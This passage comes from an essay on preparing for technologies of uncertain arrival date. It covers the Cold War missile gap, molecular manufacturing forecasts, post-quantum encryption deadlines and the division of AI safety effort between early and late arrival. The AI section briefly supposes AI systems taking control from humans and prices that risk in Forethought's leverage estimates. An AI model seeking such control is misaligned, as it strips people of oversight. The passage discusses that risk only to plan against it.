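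The effect on the arms race is a little clearer. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official publicly described how far ahead the United States was. Many historians think Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to make up for being behind. If so, the United States, which had feared being second, made Soviet leaders fear the same thing, and the result was far more dangerous than wasted money.

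Dispersing bombers and putting missiles on submarines made it harder to destroy American forces in a surprise attack, and those measures remained useful when the gap disappeared. They also gave the president less reason to fire first in a crisis. Large numbers of accurate land-based missiles, by contrast, were more threatening to the Soviets, who could not tell whether the Americans meant to use them for retaliation or for a first strike. In 1958, a planner worried about an early Soviet force could have given priority to the survivable weapons and waited for better photographs before deciding how many missiles to build.

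Better observation revealed in 1949 that the Soviet bomb had come early, which settled the argument over its timing. The argument over Soviet missiles ended the same way in 1961, when observation showed there were far fewer than people had feared. If forecasters had responded to the 1949 mistake by making every later estimate earlier, they would have made the 1958 overestimate of Soviet missiles worse.

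### Preparing for molecular manufacturing

Supporters of molecular manufacturing, which would assemble products molecule by molecule, imagined a tabletop "nanofactory" that could make most things, including another nanofactory. If every nanofactory copied itself once a day, one would become about a billion in 30 days. Supporters expected nanofactories to make cheap medicines and computers, but also weapons that a state or a small group could produce in enormous numbers.

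Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002 to study these effects. In *A Time to Prepare*, Treder (2005) wrote that molecular manufacturing might become a reality by 2010, likely would by 2015 and almost certainly would by 2020. These dates assumed that the theory was sound. As of October 2026, no nanofactory existed.

The argument for preparing early depended only on the earliest plausible arrival date. The Federation of American Scientists' *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) gives the fullest version. It argues that the technology might arrive in as little as ten years. Controlling it would probably require an international administration, which governments might take more than ten years to design, fund and set up, so preparation had to begin at once.

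The article adds that the last stage of development would come with little warning. Engineers could design a whole nanofactory before anyone had built the first assembler, a machine able to copy itself, so a working nanofactory might follow the assembler in well under a year. Development would also become cheaper. A programme that needed billions of dollars in 2003 might cost only $100 million ten years later, which many companies and countries could afford. An agreement might no longer be possible once so many could build the technology.

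Most of this reasoning holds even if the probability of arrival by 2013 was only a few per cent. Its weakest part is the jump from needing to study the problem to needing a large institution. Officials in 2003 could not have known which machines to inspect or which materials to control, and a treaty based on the wrong design might have been useless. Phoenix later reversed his position on the safest way to develop the technology. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), he preferred gradual work by an open community of hobbyists and academics to a secret government project.

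The claim about 2020 did the most damage to the forecasters' record. If "almost certainly" meant 95% and a sceptic gave arrival by 2020 a 5% chance, the absence of nanofactories was 19 times as likely under the sceptic's forecast as under theirs. If "might" by 2010 meant 10% and a sceptic had said 1%, the absence of nanofactories in 2010 was only 1.1 times as likely under the sceptic's forecast. The case for early preparation needed only the modest claim about 2010, but the organisation had staked its credibility on the much bolder one about 2020.

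### Scenarios with a fixed arrival

In 2007 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology brought together more than 50 people from six continents to write scenarios. They worked for several months by telephone, internet chat and shared documents, and produced eight stories. The center wrote in its introduction that the scenarios "are not predictions", but the participants' one instruction was to assume that nanofactories would arrive no later than 2022.

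A fixed date is acceptable in a scenario, since it lets people concentrate on what would happen and how governments would cope. The organisers also wanted readers to look for policies that worked in several of the stories, but they included no story in which the technology came late or failed. Without an equivalent of Shell's "phantom" scenarios, readers could not use the stories to judge how much they would regret preparing too soon.

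The disclaimer also appeared alongside plain predictions, such as the statement in the same introduction that the technology "can be expected to arrive relatively soon". A year earlier, in *Predicting the Future*, Treder (2006) had repeated "likely by 2015, and almost certainly by 2020" and then wrote that the organisation did not claim to predict the future. He meant that it could not foresee the details of the machines, but readers could hardly distinguish that from predicting when they would arrive.

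When the scenarios came out, Treder admitted that 15 years was "arguably optimistic" but not outrageous. ScienceBlog's *Scenario Series Depicts Nanotech Revolution* lists the recent events he had in mind, such as new research grants, a technical roadmap and a review by the US National Research Council. The review had called for experiments but found that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurately such factories might work, so it did not support any particular date.

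### What the preparation cost, and later estimates

Preparation consisted mainly of articles, talks, workshops and scenarios. The group built no defences, and no government set up the international administration that its supporters wanted. The total cost of the preparation is unknown. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that looked into the field in 2015, found no revenue figure for the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Two similar groups had revenues of $814,135 and $2,194 in 2013. Phoenix thought that the world was spending only about $1 million a year on the technology itself in 2014, excluding any secret work.

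Judging by these sums, the false alarm cost little money, but it also did other harm. Phoenix recalled that working on the idea began to damage scientists' careers in the mid-1990s, partly because people doubted it was possible and partly because leaders of the wider nanotechnology industry feared that talk of its risks would frighten politicians into cutting their funding. Warnings about an early date can therefore make it harder to do the research that would show whether the date is right. The evidence for this is one participant's account, and he had an interest in explaining why the field had stalled.

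Open Philanthropy's investigators interviewed five people, who disagreed about whether the technology was possible and when it might arrive. Phoenix and Eric Drexler, the engineer who had first proposed it, thought dangerous forms might be possible within a decade if someone made a substantial investment and researchers agreed on a method. The other three expected it later. Funding was $1 million a year, too little to meet the first condition. Forecasters should state when a forecast depends on funding so that planners can track the funding.

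The interviewees also thought that sudden progress was extremely unlikely to surprise close observers, unless a government ran a secret project. They disagreed about how plausible such a project was. Phoenix said that it might need only ten years and could avoid attention by hiring capable scientists who were not famous.

In 2022 a researcher with a relevant doctorate, who had thought about molecular manufacturing on and off for nearly two years, published rough probabilities for it. He put the chance that it is physically possible at between 20% and 70%. If it is possible, his median for its arrival was about 2110. He gave a 1–2% chance that it would arrive by 2040 without being preceded by transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. When he included cases in which such AI comes first and speeds up the work, his estimate for arrival by 2040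 was 4–5%. He warned that all these numbers were unstable guesses.

He still wanted two or three people to be spending at least half their time on the subject within three years. They might work out what they would do if they knew the technology was coming in 2032, and decide which laboratories and results to watch. He expected a long period of visible progress before the technology arrived, which is a reason to wait, but he thought some groundwork takes time and has to be done before the rest. He did not want anyone to speed up the technology, and he worried that public excitement could do so.

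The hazard-rate rule gives a rough test of that proposal. A chance of 1–2% over the 18 years to 2040 is about 0.06–0.11% a year. Three researchers costing a total of $600,000 a year would be worth funding if their work would prevent a loss of more than 900 to 1,800 times that amount, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. If it prevented only 1% of the harm, the total harm would have to exceed about $54 billion to $108 billion. A war with a new class of weapons could easily cost more than that.

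A large programme fails the same test. If it cost $1 billion a year and also reduced the harm by 1%, the total harm would have to be at least $90 trillion to justify it, which is not far below the world's yearly output. Funding a few researchers would still be justified even if the probability estimate were fairly far off. It depends more on whether they would prevent 1% of the harm, and nobody has good evidence about that. Monitoring is the easiest part to justify, because it would show when the low probability estimate should be raised.

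By this reasoning, the small effort of the 2000s was about the right size, even though the forecast behind it was badly wrong. If governments had believed the forecast and spent billions, they would have gained very little from it by 2026.

### The cases together

| Case | Early date | Likely or critical date | What happened | Main preparation and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | None stated | None stated | Germany never came close, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945 | Building the bomb first, for about $2 billion |
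| Soviet atomic bomb | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | The Soviets tested a bomb on 29 August 1949 | An interim detection network, for far less than a weapons programme |
| Soviet surprise attack | None stated | Mid-1954 | No attack came | A rapid military build-up, which the Korean War makes hard to cost separately |
| Soviet missile force | 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962, if the Soviets chose to build them | None stated | Analysts put the force at 10–25 launchers in September 1961 | Safer bases and more missiles, with no agreed total cost |
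| Molecular manufacturing | 2010 | 2015 | It had not arrived by October 2026 | Articles, workshops and scenarios, on a small but unknown budget |

This table is not a reliable guide to how often technologies arrive early, because memorable cases are more likely to be recorded. People remember the Soviet bomb because it came as a shock, and the missile gap because it became an election issue. They seldom write about a technology that arrived roughly when experts expected it, or about a modest precaution that turned out to be unnecessary. Suppose that 10 forecasts in 100 prove much too late, and that historians discuss 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90. Early surprises would then make up almost half of the cases discussed, but only a tenth of all the forecasts. Studies that score a whole list of old forecasts give a better estimate.

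Later accounts of these cases also get details wrong. The Hoover Institution writes that the Soviet bomb came "five years ahead" of American estimates, but the documents give a most probable date less than four years after the test and an earliest date ten months after it. The Hoover Institution also argues that strategic surprises rarely come without warning. The Bitterfeld calcium seems to confirm this, but a historian who already knows about the bomb can pick out the important report from thousands of others. To judge how useful such warnings were, one would also have to count the similar reports that led to nothing, as the Air Force could with its 111 earlier alerts.

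The cases are not independent either. The surprise of the Soviet atomic test in 1949 led to the critical date of 1954, and the memory of both, along with Sputnik, made a missile gap easier to believe in. The five cases in the table can therefore provide much less evidence than five independent ones would, especially as four of them concern the United States and a military rival.

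## Quantum computers and the replacement of encryption

A large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most web traffic, messages and software updates. Nobody has built one or knows when one will exist, but governments are already replacing the vulnerable methods. The United States, Britain and the European Union have all set dates for making their most important systems safe from such a machine.

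### What a quantum computer would break

Public-key encryption lets people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret. In RSA, one common kind, each user multiplies two large prime numbers, publishes the result and keeps the primes private. For RSA-2048, the published number has 617 digits, and no ordinary computer could recover the primes from it in a reasonable time. Elliptic-curve encryption relies on a different calculation that is also easy to do but hard to reverse, and it needs much shorter keys.

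In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a quantum computer do both hard calculations quickly. Such a computer works with qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lists web connections, encrypted messaging, electronic passports and cryptocurrencies among the things that depend on elliptic curves.

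Quantum computers threaten the public-key methods that two sides use to agree on a shared secret key at the start of a connection. Anyone who breaks that exchange can read everything that follows. Not all encryption is at risk, though. The two sides usually encrypt their data with the shared key, and according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, the US standards agency NIST believes its approved methods for this step are already strong enough if they offer at least 128 bits of security.

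An eavesdropper can record an encrypted conversation today and decrypt it when a quantum computer exists. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Digital signatures, which show who issued a document or a piece of software, do not have this problem because, as Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Has a Deadline* (2026) points out, a forger needs a quantum computer at the time of the forgery. Outsiders do not know how much traffic intelligence services are storing to decrypt later.

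### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised a simple test of whether to worry. He published his argument in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015) and gave the test as a formula in a talk, *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk* (2017). Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years that migration to new encryption takes, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. Some data will be exposed if

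x + y > z

Suppose x is 10, y is 8 and z is 15. If migration starts today, the last data under the old encryption is sent at the end of year 8 and must stay secret until the end of year 18. A quantum computer could read it from the end of year 15, 3 years too soon. Data sent before the end of year 5 is safe because it no longer needs to be secret by the time the quantum computer arrives. Data sent from then until the end of year 8 is exposed, so the number of years of traffic at risk is x + y − z, or 3. To avoid any exposure, the planner would have had to start migrating 3 years ago.

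The next table keeps x and y the same and varies z.

| Quantum computer arrives | Latest start that avoids exposure | Traffic exposed if migration starts today |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 13 years ago | 13 years' worth, including 5 already sent |
| Year 15 | 3 years ago | 3 years' worth |
| Year 30 | Year 12 | None |

The migration takes 8 years, and traffic must stay secret for 10 years after it is sent. If a quantum computer arrives within the next 18 years, each year of delay exposes another year of traffic, so the decision to start now depends on the chance of arrival in that period. The secrecy period affects the start date in the same way as adding 10 years to the lead time.

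Most signatures, unlike long-lived secrets, need almost no protection after they are used. If a quantum computer that can forge signatures is 15 years away, a planner who needs 8 years to replace them can wait 7 years before starting, but if it is 5 years away, the planner is already 3 years late. The chance of early arrival therefore matters most for signatures, while for long-lived secrets even a median forecast of 15 years is a reason to have started already.

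The inequality treats z as known and leaves out the harm from exposure. A recorded message does harm only if somebody kept it, can spare the machine time to decrypt it, and still cares about its contents. Planners can also reduce the harm by migrating their most sensitive traffic first, even though this doesn't make the whole migration faster.

### Expert forecasts

The longest-running survey on when quantum computers will be able to break current encryption comes from the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation. In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani put the average chance of such a computer at 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15. The averages are ranges because the 26 experts chose from broad bands of probability. The median forecast is arrival in about 15 years at the low end of these ranges and about 10 at the high end.

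The previous edition, Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, gave a probability of 19–34% within 10 years, and about 14% within 5 years on the high reading. Some of the rise since then may be noise. Marin Ivezic, who runs a quantum-security consultancy, reviewed the new edition in an article also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026). He notes that 32 experts answered in 2024 but only 26 in the latest survey. He adds that one of the answer bands runs from 30% to 70%, so a few people changing bands can move the average a lot. None of the 26 works in China, which the report describes as the most likely challenger to North America's lead. Mosca also heads a company in the field, so he has an interest in people taking the probabilities seriously, although he did not supply them.

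The experts estimated when a computer could factor an RSA-2048 number within 24 hours. That time limit is stricter than necessary for harvested data, because an intelligence service with a ten-year-old recording could easily wait a week. Most of the 22 experts who answered a question about secret research thought such research could change the timeline by two years or more. Both points suggest that z is earlier for harvested secrets than the survey's headline figures indicate.

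### The falling number of qubits

Researchers also estimate how large a machine would have to be. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers would combine many of them into each logical qubit, which is reliable enough for a long calculation. Most published estimates give the number of physical qubits.

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that factoring an RSA-2048 number would take 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to under a million without assuming better hardware. Gidney used approximate arithmetic that needs fewer logical qubits, stored idle qubits more densely, and gave less space to preparing the special states that the calculation consumes.

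The 2025 design takes about 5 days, compared with 8 hours for the 2019 design. Multiplying qubits by running time gives about 6.7 million qubit-days for the 2019 design and 4.5 million for the 2025 one, so the total fell by only a third. But a smaller machine is easier to build, so needing fewer qubits is still progress towards an attack.

Estimates fell again in 2026, as this table shows.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
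|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 29,588 | About 1 hour |

The lowest figures come from Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*. Most of them work for Alice & Bob, a French company developing cat qubits, which are designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error. They assume that a qubit goes about 100 years without an error of that kind. According to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*, the company has measured an average of 44 minutes, less than a millionth as long. Pappalardo and colleagues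 estimate that if the average were about an hour, the attack would need about 45,000 qubits, still far below Gidney's figure. The estimates of 20 million and 23,000 assume different kinds of hardware, so the fall from one to the other should not be read as an improvement in machines, as Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) warns.

Gidney saw no way to cut his figure by another factor of ten under the same physical assumptions. *The Pinnacle Architecture*, published in February 2026, lowered the estimate to 100,000 physical qubits, but with a different family of error-correcting codes. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) cautions that such codes are likely to make the calculation much slower.

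The hardware is far behind even the lowest estimates. Jacobs reports in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* that IBM's Condor chip had 1,121 qubits in 2025 and that IBM aimed to build a machine with 100,000 by 2033. Researchers have held as many as 6,100 atoms in place as qubits, but that array is not a computer that could run the attack. Sceptics can reasonably say that theory has progressed much faster than hardware.

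The first machine might also break few keys. At Gidney's estimate of 5 days per key, it could break about 73 RSA-2048 keys a year, so its owner would use it only on the most valuable recordings. Pappalardo and colleagues' machine could break about 8,500 elliptic-curve keys a year. Most people's old messages would be safe for some time after the first machine arrives, though a foreign ministry's might not be.

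### Deadlines for an unknown date

The White House's National Security Memorandum 10 (NSM-10), issued in May 2022, set 2035 as the target for moving federal systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks from both quantum and ordinary computers. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024. Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) lists them as ML-KEM, which two sides use to agree on a shared key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, which are for digital signatures.

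On 27 October 2026 NIST published the final version of its schedule for retiring the old methods. It will deprecate them after 2030, meaning that users may keep them only if they accept the risk, and disallow them after 2035. President Trump's order of 22 June, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), had already set earlier deadlines for the most important federal systems, which must use new methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* describes this as bringing the deadlines forward by about four to five years.

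| Government | Most important systems | Remaining systems |
|---|---|---|
| United States | End of 2030 for keys, end of 2031 for signatures | 2035 |
| European Union | End of 2030 for high-risk uses | End of 2035 for medium-risk uses |
| United Kingdom | 2031 | 2035 |
| Australia | 2030 | 2030 |

The British and European dates come from Live Trading News, and Australia's from GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* (2026). Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft have set themselves an earlier date of 2029, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era*.

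The 2030 and 2035 dates for retiring the old encryption methods are planning dates, not forecasts of when a quantum computer will be able to break them. Gidney supports both dates, although he does not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030. He explains, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

On the survey's figures, a system that migrates in 2035 has a 28–49% chance of being late. Under the newsvendor rule, that chance is acceptable only if a year of being unready is between about 1 and 2.6 times as bad as a year of being ready too soon. That assumption may be reasonable for many of the lower-risk systems with old equipment for which NIST intends the period from 2030 to 2035, but it would be hard to defend for a system that controls a power grid.

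Even the 2030 date offers little protection for long-lived secrets. Data sent under the old encryption in December 2030 that must stay secret for 10 years is safe only if no quantum computer can read it before the end of 2040. Based on the survey, the chance that one will exist by then is roughly 51–70%. Agencies with such secrets should therefore migrate the systems that handle them first, and before 2030 if they can.

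An earlier deadline for everything might not be achievable. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years, which NIST counts from the publication of a standard until organisations have fully installed it. At that pace, the current change would finish between 2034 and 2044. Vendors have to build the new methods into their products, and customers then have to buy those products and make them work with older equipment. NIST says the new deadlines "leave little margin", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026).

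### Cost and adoption

In July 2024 the White House estimated that migrating federal systems between 2025 and 2035 would cost about $7.1 billion, excluding national security systems. No comparable figure exists for the world, and the 2026 order contains no updated estimate. If the government will have to migrate eventually, migrating early wastes only part of that money. At an interest rate of 3%, spending all of it five years sooner costs about $1 billion, plus any loss from scrapping equipment before it wears out. The waste is much larger if a quantum computer that can break current encryption is never built.

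In his 2017 talk, Mosca warned that a rushed migration would be expensive and disruptive and would lead to vulnerable implementations. Laurent Leloup of the Global Quantum Threat Alliance called the American order a "brutal acceleration" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*, but he meant this as a warning to organisations that had done too little.

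The new methods also take up more space. An ML-DSA-44 signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for RSA-3072 (Regenscheid 2026, slides for NIST). Web browsers can handle the larger signatures, but satellite navigation and radio messages between cars have little spare capacity.

Adoption has been fastest where a few companies control the software. In late October 2025, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported that more than half of the human traffic on its network used post-quantum methods to agree on keys. These methods protect connections against later decryption, but not against forged signatures.

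Organisations that have to change their own systems are much slower. BriefGlance's *Quantum Threat Looms as Cryptographic Readiness Lags* summarises a survey in which 40% of American organisations were preparing, down from 41% a year earlier, although 54% of the security staff surveyed expected a quantum computer to break current encryption within five years. The survey came from a vendor, so it may exaggerate the threat, but a vendor has less reason to understate preparation. The Government Accountability Office also found in October 2026 that federal agencies had not prepared adequately, and that some had not fully identified their vulnerable systems.

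### Doubts about the computer and about the cure

Some cryptographers have doubted that the threat is worth much effort. In 2016 slides on aumasson.jp, Jean-Philippe Aumasson wrote that he did not expect quantum computers within 100 years, while others expected them in less than 10. He asked readers how much they would pay for insurance.

Deciding when to start replacing encryption does not require a confident forecast. Suppose an organisation must keep its data secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to migrate, and thinks there is only a 10% chance that within 18 years a quantum computer will be able to break its current encryption. Starting a year earlier is worthwhile if the harm from exposing a year of traffic would be more than ten times the cost of starting earlier. A defence ministry would probably start early, while a shop whose most sensitive data is next month's prices could wait for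 ordinary software updates to replace most of its encryption.

A more troubling objection is that the replacement may be weaker than the original. Cryptographers have studied RSA since the 1970s and have had much less time to attack the new methods. In 2022 two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate that NIST was still considering, in 62 minutes without a quantum computer. Anyone who had replaced RSA with SIKE to guard against possible future quantum attacks would have been left open to attack by existing computers.

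The usual reply is to run an old method and a new one together, so that an attacker has to break both. NIST allows this hybrid approach. Suppose there is a 49% chance that a quantum computer breaks the old method while the data is still sensitive, and a 5% chance that somebody finds a serious flaw in the new one. If these events are independent, the chance that the hybrid fails is about 2.5%.

Hybrids need more bandwidth and more complicated software, which can contain mistakes. But they make it much less dangerous to migrate too soon, because if the new method fails, the old one still protects the data as well as before. SIKE is therefore a much better argument against dropping the old methods early than against adding new ones now. Pappalardo and colleagues also recommend hybrids during the transition.

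### Why early planning is easier to justify here

Planners know what to install, unlike those who wanted to control molecular manufacturing in 2003. A bank can get published standards today, test products that use them, and replace a method that turns out to be flawed. Security specialists call the ability to make such replacements easily "crypto-agility". It would be useful even if nobody built a large quantum computer, because ordinary attacks also sometimes break encryption.

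Waiting for a warning is also unusually risky, because even replacing all encryption overnight wouldn't protect harvested data that still needed to be secret. Agencies can still wait for better evidence before replacing digital signatures on equipment that is difficult to update, provided they can finish before a forger has a quantum computer.

Replacing encryption does not bring a quantum computer closer, and it removes part of the reason to build one. A state that hoped to read its rivals' messages would gain less if they had already replaced their encryption. Some of the incentive would remain, however. Babbush and colleagues estimate that an old type of Bitcoin address holds more than 1.7 million bitcoins, many of which nobody can move to safer addresses because the owners have lost their keys.

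Research on the threat can help attackers more directly, since anyone who shows that an attack needs fewer qubits also shows how to carry it out. Babbush and colleagues therefore withheld their circuits and published a mathematical proof that lets others check the estimate without seeing the method. The secrecy may have gained little time. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that they released the work in March 2026 and that by June another group had openly published a construction requiring similar computing resources.

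## Artificial intelligence: dividing effort between early and late arrival

Governments that are replacing encryption know what to install, so they mainly have to decide when. People preparing for advanced AI also have to decide what to do, and the answer depends on when it arrives. If AI can do most research within three years, the most useful safety methods are ones that researchers can already test. If AI takes twenty years to reach that point, training students or founding a new field of research may achieve much more. Planners cannot use the same money and staff for both, so they have to divide them between the early case and the late one.

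### Why the less likely case can deserve more effort

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. He left out later arrival and no arrival because current work would probably matter less in those cases. Almost everyone at the time thought late arrival was much more likely, but he argued that extra work on the early case might still be worth more, mainly because of diminishing returns.

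Nobody knows how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. Suppose it could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with a 25% chance for each tenfold range. Raising the total effort from 10 researcher-years to 100 adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds the same 25 points but takes ten times as much extra work. One more researcher-year adds about 0.11 points if the total is 100, and only 0.011 if the total is 1,000. In general, the value of a little extra work is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total effort people will make before they need the solution.

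If AI arrives early, people will have had less time to work on the problem, so x is smaller and each extra year of work adds more. Today's researchers are also the only ones who can prepare for an early arrival, while many others will be able to prepare for a late one. Cotton-Barratt put this into a formula:

v(S) / v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

S is the early case and L is the late one. The terms are as follows.

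- v is the value of a little extra work done now.
- p is the probability of that case.
- n is how relevant today's work will be, compared with work done just before AI arrives. It allows for people having a better idea of what will be useful soon than of what will be useful in 50 years.
- r is the total relevant work the problem will receive in time, if that case occurs. The late case is on top in this ratio because a larger total makes extra work less valuable.

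Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, eight for the first ratio and five for each of the others. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, and

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

So extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable as extra work on the late case, although early arrival was less than a quarter as likely. With the other two medians unchanged, work on the early case would still be more valuable if early arrival had only a 7% chance, given arrival within 70 years.

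The result depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish, as Cotton-Barratt warned. For example, if the chance of success rose with the square root of total work, extra work would be only about 3.2 times as valuable in the case with a tenth of the total. The result would then be 1.04, which favours neither case.

### When work attracts more work

The formula assumes that extra work today has no effect on how much other people do later. That is doubtful, since a good paper or a new research group may draw others into the field. Cotton-Barratt therefore built a second model on the opposite assumption, that work on each problem grows exponentially from the work already done, so adding 1% to the work done so far leaves the total 1% higher at every later date.

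With the same diminishing returns, that 1% raises the chance of success by the same amount whether AI comes early or late. The value of an extra researcher-year then depends on what percentage it adds to past work, h:

v(S) / v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The median estimate was that people had done three times as much work on the late case. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work on the late case is about one and a half times as valuable as extra work on the early case. This model favours the late case partly because it assumes that exponential growth does not level off before AI arrives.

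The next table shows how far the results vary if all the lowest or all the highest of the colleagues' estimates are multiplied together. A number above 1 favours the early case.

| Assumption about later work | Lowest estimates | Medians | Highest estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's work does not affect it | 0.12 | 3.3 | 153 |
| It grows in proportion to past work | 0.17 | 0.66 | 17 |

The extremes combine different people's answers, so perhaps nobody believed either of them. The medians also deserve little trust, because they come from so few people. Cotton-Barratt thought that the truth lay somewhere between the two models, and that the models only weakly supported doing more for the early case. His safer conclusion was that both cases are worth keeping in mind, because an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other.

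The inputs have also changed since 2015. Cotton-Barratt's early period ends in 2035, and many forecasts now place a large share of the probability before then. If early and late arrival are equally likely, the first ratio is 1 instead of 0.22, which makes both results about 4.5 times larger. But many more people now work on early arrival. If they have done three times as much work as those preparing for late arrival, the growth model gives 1 × 1/3 = 0.33, which favours the late case more strongly than it did in 2015. A shorter forecast alone therefore does not show that the early case needs more people.

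### Direct work or building a field

The growth model reflects an argument that Ord made a year earlier, in a 2014 essay on the timing of work to reduce existential risk. Cotton-Barratt summarised Ord's considerations as mostly favouring setting a direction and helping the field grow in the short term, and leaving most direct work until later. He replied that uncertainty about the date is a reason to do more direct work now, because recruiting people into a field could take decades to produce results, and AI or some other catastrophe might come first.

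Suppose a researcher can spend this year either on a safety problem that matters only if AI comes within 10 years, or on recruiting students who will together do three years of research after that. The chance of arrival within 10 years is 25%. If AI comes later, the field will have received ten times as much work in total, so assume each year of research is worth a tenth as much. Recruiting is then worth 0.75 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.225, and direct work is worth 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. Direct work is slightly better, but recruiting would be better if it produced four years of research instead of three.

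Because the best activities for early and late arrival differ so much, Cotton-Barratt suggested separate efforts for each rather than one strategy for both. He also suspected that people would neglect the early case to avoid looking foolish. Someone might reasonably spend 20 years preparing for an event with a 1% chance, but if it did not happen, the work would probably look like a waste of time and the 1% would look far too high. People may also prefer problems that feel close and concrete, which would favor the early case, but he thought the fear of looking foolish was probably stronger.

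By the mid-2020s, some people who worked on AI risk had the opposite complaint. In the debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argued that efforts to reduce existential risk overemphasise plans that help if AI arrives in less than ten years. Abram, the other participant, put the chance of fast, self-improving general AI by 2029 at around 50%, but admitted that his median moved between years and decades depending on whom he had talked to most recently. A planner whose forecast shifts that much should be slow to stop preparing for either early or late arrival.

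### Where effort might achieve most

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note published in January 2026, compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, it considers how much good a person or funder could do if that date were correct, which it calls leverage, and sets aside how likely the date is.

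For people trying to prevent AI systems from taking control from humans, leverage depends on how much they can reduce the risk of a takeover and how good the future would be without one. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a small group of people then seizes power.

Two researchers, Mia and Will, estimated the second part by multiplying the probabilities of four things: avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures to improve those values or to strike fair bargains between them.

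Mia's estimate of the risk of extreme concentration of power depends on the arrival date. For arrival in 2027, Mia gave the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, and a 22% chance of a coup there if it did. China had a 10% chance of gaining the advantage, and a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if it did. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%. For 2035, the American coup risk falls to 10% because governments have had longer to prepare, but China's chance of gaining the advantage rises to 30%. The total is then about 21%.

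Multiplying all four probabilities gives the values below. A value of 1 would mean that a future without AI takeover was certain to be close to the best possible.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Mia | Will |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Mia and Will disagree by a factor of three to five about how good the future would be, but both give 2035 the highest value. Mia's figure for 2035 is 29% higher than for 2027, and Will's is 54% higher. Reducing takeover risk by 1 percentage point if AI arrives in 2035 would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if it arrives in 2027.

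These numbers are fragile. Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, which lowers the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to 75%. More seriously, Mia and Will write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They consider the method more important than the figures.

To choose which case to work on, a planner also has to account for how likely each one is. If arrival around 2035 is twice as likely as arrival by 2027, the risk reduction needed in the 2027 case doubles to between 2.6 and 3.1 points.

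The best target also depends on what someone can contribute. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably aim at the early case, where there are too few of them. Funders should aim closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027. New organisations take time to build, and if AI progress is slower, funders may later be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers that humans can still control.

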